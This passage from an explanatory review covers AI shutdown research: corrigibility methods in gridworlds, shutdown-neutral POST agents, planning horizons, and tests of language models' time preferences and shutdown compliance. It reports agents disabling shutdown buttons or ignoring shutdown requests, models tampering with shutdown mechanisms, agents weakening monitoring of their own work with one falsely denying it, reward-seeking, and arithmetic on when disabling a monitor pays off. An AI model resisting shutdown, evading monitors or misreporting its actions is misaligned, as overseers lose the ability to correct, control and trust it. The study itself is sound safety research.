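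Hudson tested the method in two small gridworlds. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90 per cent chance of shutting the agent down. One tile represented a proper shutdown order and the other an improper one, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. The table shows the results over 64 training runs with both tiles active at the start.

| Agent | Accepted the proper shutdown |
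|---|---|
| Transformed | 89% |
| Standard | 6% |
| Standard, with a reward of 128 for accepting | 9% |
| Unable to refuse orders | 0% |

The agent that couldn't refuse orders often disabled the proper tile instead, which is what the theory predicts.

In the other gridworld, the agent collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent collect only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted the update in 95 to 98 per cent of tests, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5 per cent for a standard agent. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful (96 per cent) but less well when it was scarce (74 per cent). The agent that couldn't refuse updates picked very little fruit under supervision and collected less ripe fruit than the standard agent.

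Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and that people may not know what correction to make. The design also gives the agent a working veto and relies on training to stop the agent from using it. If the original goal is far-sighted, the agent still takes large one-off risks for lasting gains.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. For example, an agent might prefer a 100-step life in which it earns more money to one in which it earns less, but it has no preference between any 100-step life and any 200-step life. These preferences violate Completeness, so the Third Theorem doesn't apply.

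An impatient agent still has a preference about shutdown and will interfere with the shutdown button if doing so requires giving up little enough reward. A POST agent isn't supposed to give up anything to change how long it runs, but it can be as patient as the designer likes when comparing runs of the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any step.

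In the shutdown example with γ = 0.99, the agent compares its options separately for each possible lifetime. If humans shut it down after one step, it earns 1 by leaving the button alone and −4 by trying to disable it. If it runs forever, it earns 100 by leaving the button alone and 95 by trying to disable it. Trying to disable the button is worse by 5 in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone.

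Thornley defines a lack of preference by behaviour: the agent chooses between the options at random. To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues use a method called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same short game many times and can't tell which round it is in. In round i, its reward for collecting a coin is multiplied by

λ^(N − (i−1)/k),

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length of game, k is the number of possible lengths and λ is a constant below 1. The factor penalises repeating a length, not waiting for a reward.

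Suppose there are two lengths and λ is 0.9, as in the experiments. If the agent has chosen the long game eight times and the short one twice, the factor in round 11 is 0.73 for another long game and 1.37 for a short one. Since the agent can't keep count, its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can in each game.

In the main gridworld, a game lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. Agents with an ordinary reward function pressed the button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split, the ordinary agents scored 0.20 and the DReST agents 0.99.

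Both kinds of agent learned to collect coins about equally fast. The ordinary agents collected 94 per cent of the coin value available at the game length they chose, and the DReST agents collected 90 per cent. Thornley and colleagues therefore consider the method's effect on performance small in this setting. But an agent that chooses the short game half the time can collect an average coin value of at most 2.5 per game, compared with 3 for one that always delays shutdown. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

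These gridworlds involve no chance events, but a real-world agent can rarely be sure how long it will run. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses lengths at random won't make sacrifices to change the odds of each length. Doing so would be like deciding to settle a question with a coin toss and then paying to bias the coin. They describe their detailed argument for this claim as plausible but somewhat speculative, and they plan to test the claim in gridworlds with random events.

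Hudson objects that an agent that ignores its influence on its own lifespan may base its choices on very unlikely events. Suppose it gives a short run and a long run equal weight. An ordinary plan is worth 10 in either case. A reckless plan is worth 5 in a short run and 30 in a long one, but humans will almost certainly shut the agent down for trying it. The agent scores this plan at 17.5, so it chooses the reckless plan and almost always gets 5. Hudson warns that such choices could make the agent perform poorly or resist correction.

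Neutrality about length can also make a patient agent less cautious. In the hazard example, suppose ruin means the agent stops running. For a run of any given length, the risky action yields twice as much per step as the safe one, so a neutral agent takes it at every discount factor. A designer wants this behavior if the agent stops because a human switches it off, but it is dangerous if the agent stops because of an accident that also destroys its surroundings, unless the reward function counts that damage.

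### Harms that come late

Steep discounting makes an agent disregard slow harms as well as the benefits of tampering. An agent with γ = 0.98 leaves the button alone in the shutdown example, but it gives a loss 1,000 steps away a weight of less than two billionths. It would accept a loss of a million units then for an extra 0.002 units now. An agent with a deadline gives no weight to losses after the deadline.

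A MONA agent avoids slow harms only if the overseer foresees them. Suppose the agent recommends a pesticide that builds up in groundwater over ten years. If the overseer doesn't expect the buildup, approval gives the agent no reason to choose another pesticide, and the later damage doesn't count against the original recommendation. Basing approval on the actual damage would fix this problem, but it would also make approval depend on outcomes, which is how hacking returned in the loan setting.

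Hudson's transformation and POST don't require a low discount factor, so they can give slow harms as much weight as the original goal does, but no more. If the original goal has γ = 0.98, the transformed agent still accepts a later loss of a million units to gain an extra 0.002 now, unless someone corrects it first.

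## Do trained AI systems behave as these theorems describe?

The theorems describe agents that maximise a known sum of rewards, but training an AI system may not produce such an agent. People also use "horizon" for three things that can differ: the discount factor in the training algorithm, the length of the training episodes (single runs of a task, each with its own reward), and the time preference a system shows in its choices after training.

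### Why training need not fix the horizon

Suppose engineers train a system on the hazard example, without discounting, in episodes of 60 steps. The best policy takes the risk at every step, because an optimal agent plays safe only with 70 or more steps left. The engineers then let the system run for 1,000 steps. If it has learned to always take the risk, or to always plan 60 steps ahead, it will almost certainly end in ruin. But if it has learned to maximise its total reward until it stops running, and it knows when that will be, it plays safe for the first 931 steps. All three systems earn the same reward in training, so the engineers can't tell from the training results which one they have.

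The discount factor used in training also applies per step, and a step has no fixed duration. For a language model, a step may be one token (a word or part of a word) or a whole action, such as running a program. A discount factor of 0.99 per token gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, or about a paragraph, even if that paragraph gives advice about a pension that pays out in 40 years.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the period whose outcomes training actively pushes a model to optimise, which may differ from what engineers would call an episode. A model may still come to care about what happens after the episode ends. Such a goal could arise by accident, or training could favour it because it gives the model a reason to score well during training.

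Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an episode can cover several conversations or only part of one, depending on which actions share a reward. Developers usually train language models with a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action then gets the same credit, so a system that cares only about the credit for its current action behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. The two can behave differently when actions earn different rewards. If a system treats months of deployment as one episode, seizing power becomes a much more plausible way for it to get a high reward.

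### Short horizons for inaccurate models

Engineers may train with a short horizon even when they care about the distant future, because a short horizon can limit the effect of estimation errors when data is scarce. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained this in 2015. Suppose pulling a lever loses 1 unit of reward and has no other effect, but an agent with little data wrongly estimates that it also adds 0.05 to every later reward. With γ = 0.99, the agent expects the lever to add 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 in later rewards, so it pulls the lever and loses 1. With γ = 0.9, it expects only 0.45 and doesn't pull the lever, which is the better choice at any true horizon.

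A longer planning horizon magnifies the effect of errors in the model, while a shorter one ignores benefits that come late. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total loss that includes both effects. The part due to model error shrinks as data accumulate, so the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data. They compare the risk of a long horizon to overfitting. A longer horizon usually lets more policies be optimal for some model, and a learner choosing among more policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only by chance. The layout of the rewards also matters, as in the grid simulations by Samiei and colleagues.

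An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 to limit such errors takes the risky action in the hazard example, even if its designers care about the next thousand steps.

### Does training produce a reward maximiser?

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, later concluded that results about optimal policies mislead people about trained systems. In his view, reward is a tool for reshaping a network. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this doesn't ensure the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training. A well-known example is a game-playing system that earned reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and instead of looking for it, the system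 learned to run right, a habit that has no discount factor.

Many training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy if they run for long enough, but the proofs mainly cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and try every action in every state many times. They seldom extend to large neural networks. Turner once cited convergence as a reason to think optimal policies are relevant to trained systems, and added that anyone whose design would be unsafe at the optimum needs to explain why realistic training would make it safe. Critics objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and so a poor guide to systems with limited computing power. Turner eventually agreed with them. Even full convergence would leave the 60-step example unresolved, because it determines behaviour only in situations that training covers.

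Turner and Tadepalli tried to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if rearranging its inputs, such as the rewards for different outcomes, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In one of their examples, a learner tries five possible first moves in a video game, then uses the one that seemed best. Given enough trials, the arrangements of the rewards that lead it to choose a move other than "down" outnumber those that lead it to choose "down" by at least four to one. The result covers learners that make mistakes, but it contains no discount factor, so it can't predict the horizon at which behaviour changes. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem is limited in a different way, because it assumes, as Thorstad sets out, that the agent maximises the discounted sum of whatever reward it has learned.

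Some trained systems respond to what they believe earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a training run, all before any safety training. They made two copies of the model at each stage and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The model tended to follow the grader's preference more at later stages. At a late stage, its honesty in two tests also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

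This counts against the idea that reward never becomes a system's goal. It doesn't show how far ahead the system plans, since all these choices concerned the current task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open question whether advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### The time preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how language models discount the future by having them choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely matched hyperbolic discounting, which can't be described by a single γ. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted their choices better, and the exponential curve, which corresponds to a constant γ, fitted them worse.

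Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They then found the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices. The table converts some of these rates into discount factors. The reliability score is 1 if a single rate explains every choice.

| Model | Annual interest rate | Discount factor per year | Effective horizon (years) | Reliability |
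|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.963 | 27 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.952 | 21 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.948 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.893 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.892 | 9 | 0.80 |

Newer models tended to be more consistent, and changing the user's name made almost no difference. But many of the rates are close to what a saver might earn elsewhere, so a model could give these answers as sound financial advice without having any time preference of its own. When the prompt specified a rate between 1 and 20 per cent, each of the 15 models tested also made the matching choice at least 94 per cent of the time.

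Putting these rates into the shutdown examples would therefore be a mistake. An agent that acts once a minute and discounts at 3.8 per cent a year has an effective horizon of nearly 14 million steps. If it earned 1 per step, it would give up more than a million units of reward to avoid a 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown. A model's advice about a user's savings is not evidence that the model would make such a trade.

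Other studies found less consistent choices:

- *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models at the patient end. Four of them, including GPT-4.1, had discount factors above 1, which would mean that they value a reward more the later it comes.
- In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose or the delay shortened.
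- He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, had five models decide how much money would make up for a one-hour delay. Under two wordings of the question, Mistral Large 3's average for each continent was between $9 and $18. Under a third, its answer was $25, the highest amount allowed, for all 193 countries. Two of the other models gave much steadier answers.

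These answers may also imitate human behavior. When Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues asked a model why it had switched to a later payment, its explanation referred to how humans tend to value such rewards (*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, 2025).

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller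 Claude models in this group did so by using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's time preference directly, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it ran. At most, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. They didn't test whether the intervention changed how the model responds to risk or shutdown.

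### Does the horizon affect shutdown in practice?

No published experiment appears to have varied only a language model's planning horizon and measured the effect on shutdown avoidance, resource acquisition or risk-taking. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon of small agents in a grid, but measured reward hacking. Researchers could test the effect directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different discount factors or episode lengths, then giving every copy the same shutdown test.

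The closest evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted shutdown requests at different points in recorded software tasks. It tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points, making 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations.

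An agent that earns reward at every step until a fixed end date has less to lose from shutdown as that date approaches, so it should resist shutdown less. On SWE-bench, however, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed.

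The rise on SWE-bench doesn't refute the theory, because the reward may come only when the task is complete. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.12 when it is 20 steps away and 0.81 when it is two steps away, so a short-sighted agent would resist more as it neared completion. A learned habit of finishing nearly complete tasks would produce the same pattern without discounting. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a request's position in the recording doesn't measure elapsed time or completed work.

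The stage of the task and the signature check also had large effects. Early in the Terminal-Bench tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 21.6 per cent of tests, often describing the request as suspicious. Both the failures and the suspicions were much rarer by the end. In separate runs without the signature check, its overall failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent with the check. Fable 5's failure rate was 23 per cent without the check and zero with it.

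In the runs without the check, the kind of request that models ignored most was a notice that they had used 95 per cent of their computing budget and must stop. In the main tests, Kimi K3 responded to this request by trying to apply its fix before the budget ran out. A shorter remaining horizon may therefore prompt a system to hurry instead of stopping, although this request also differed from the others in wording.

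These tests measure only whether a model stops when asked, so a model that manipulated people into never asking would pass. Biyani and colleagues cite separate experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### Short tasks and weakened monitoring

In October 2026, as ABC News reported, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

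An agent with a short horizon can also behave this way. Suppose it will earn a reward of 10 for finishing a task in five steps, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its monitor will block it. Disabling the monitor is worth giving up 1 unit of reward now if 0.2 × 10 × γ⁵ is more than 1. This is true for any γ above about 0.87, an effective horizon of about 8 steps, and a shorter horizon is enough if the agent has to give up less. An agent with a learned habit of removing obstacles might disable the monitor without weighing future reward at all.

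The horizon probably affects how far such behaviour goes more than whether it occurs. Disabling a monitor can take a single action, so even a system with a short horizon could do it. Redwood Research argues that a system that expects its reward after one short task is unlikely to have time to disempower humans first, unless it colludes with other copies or across episodes.
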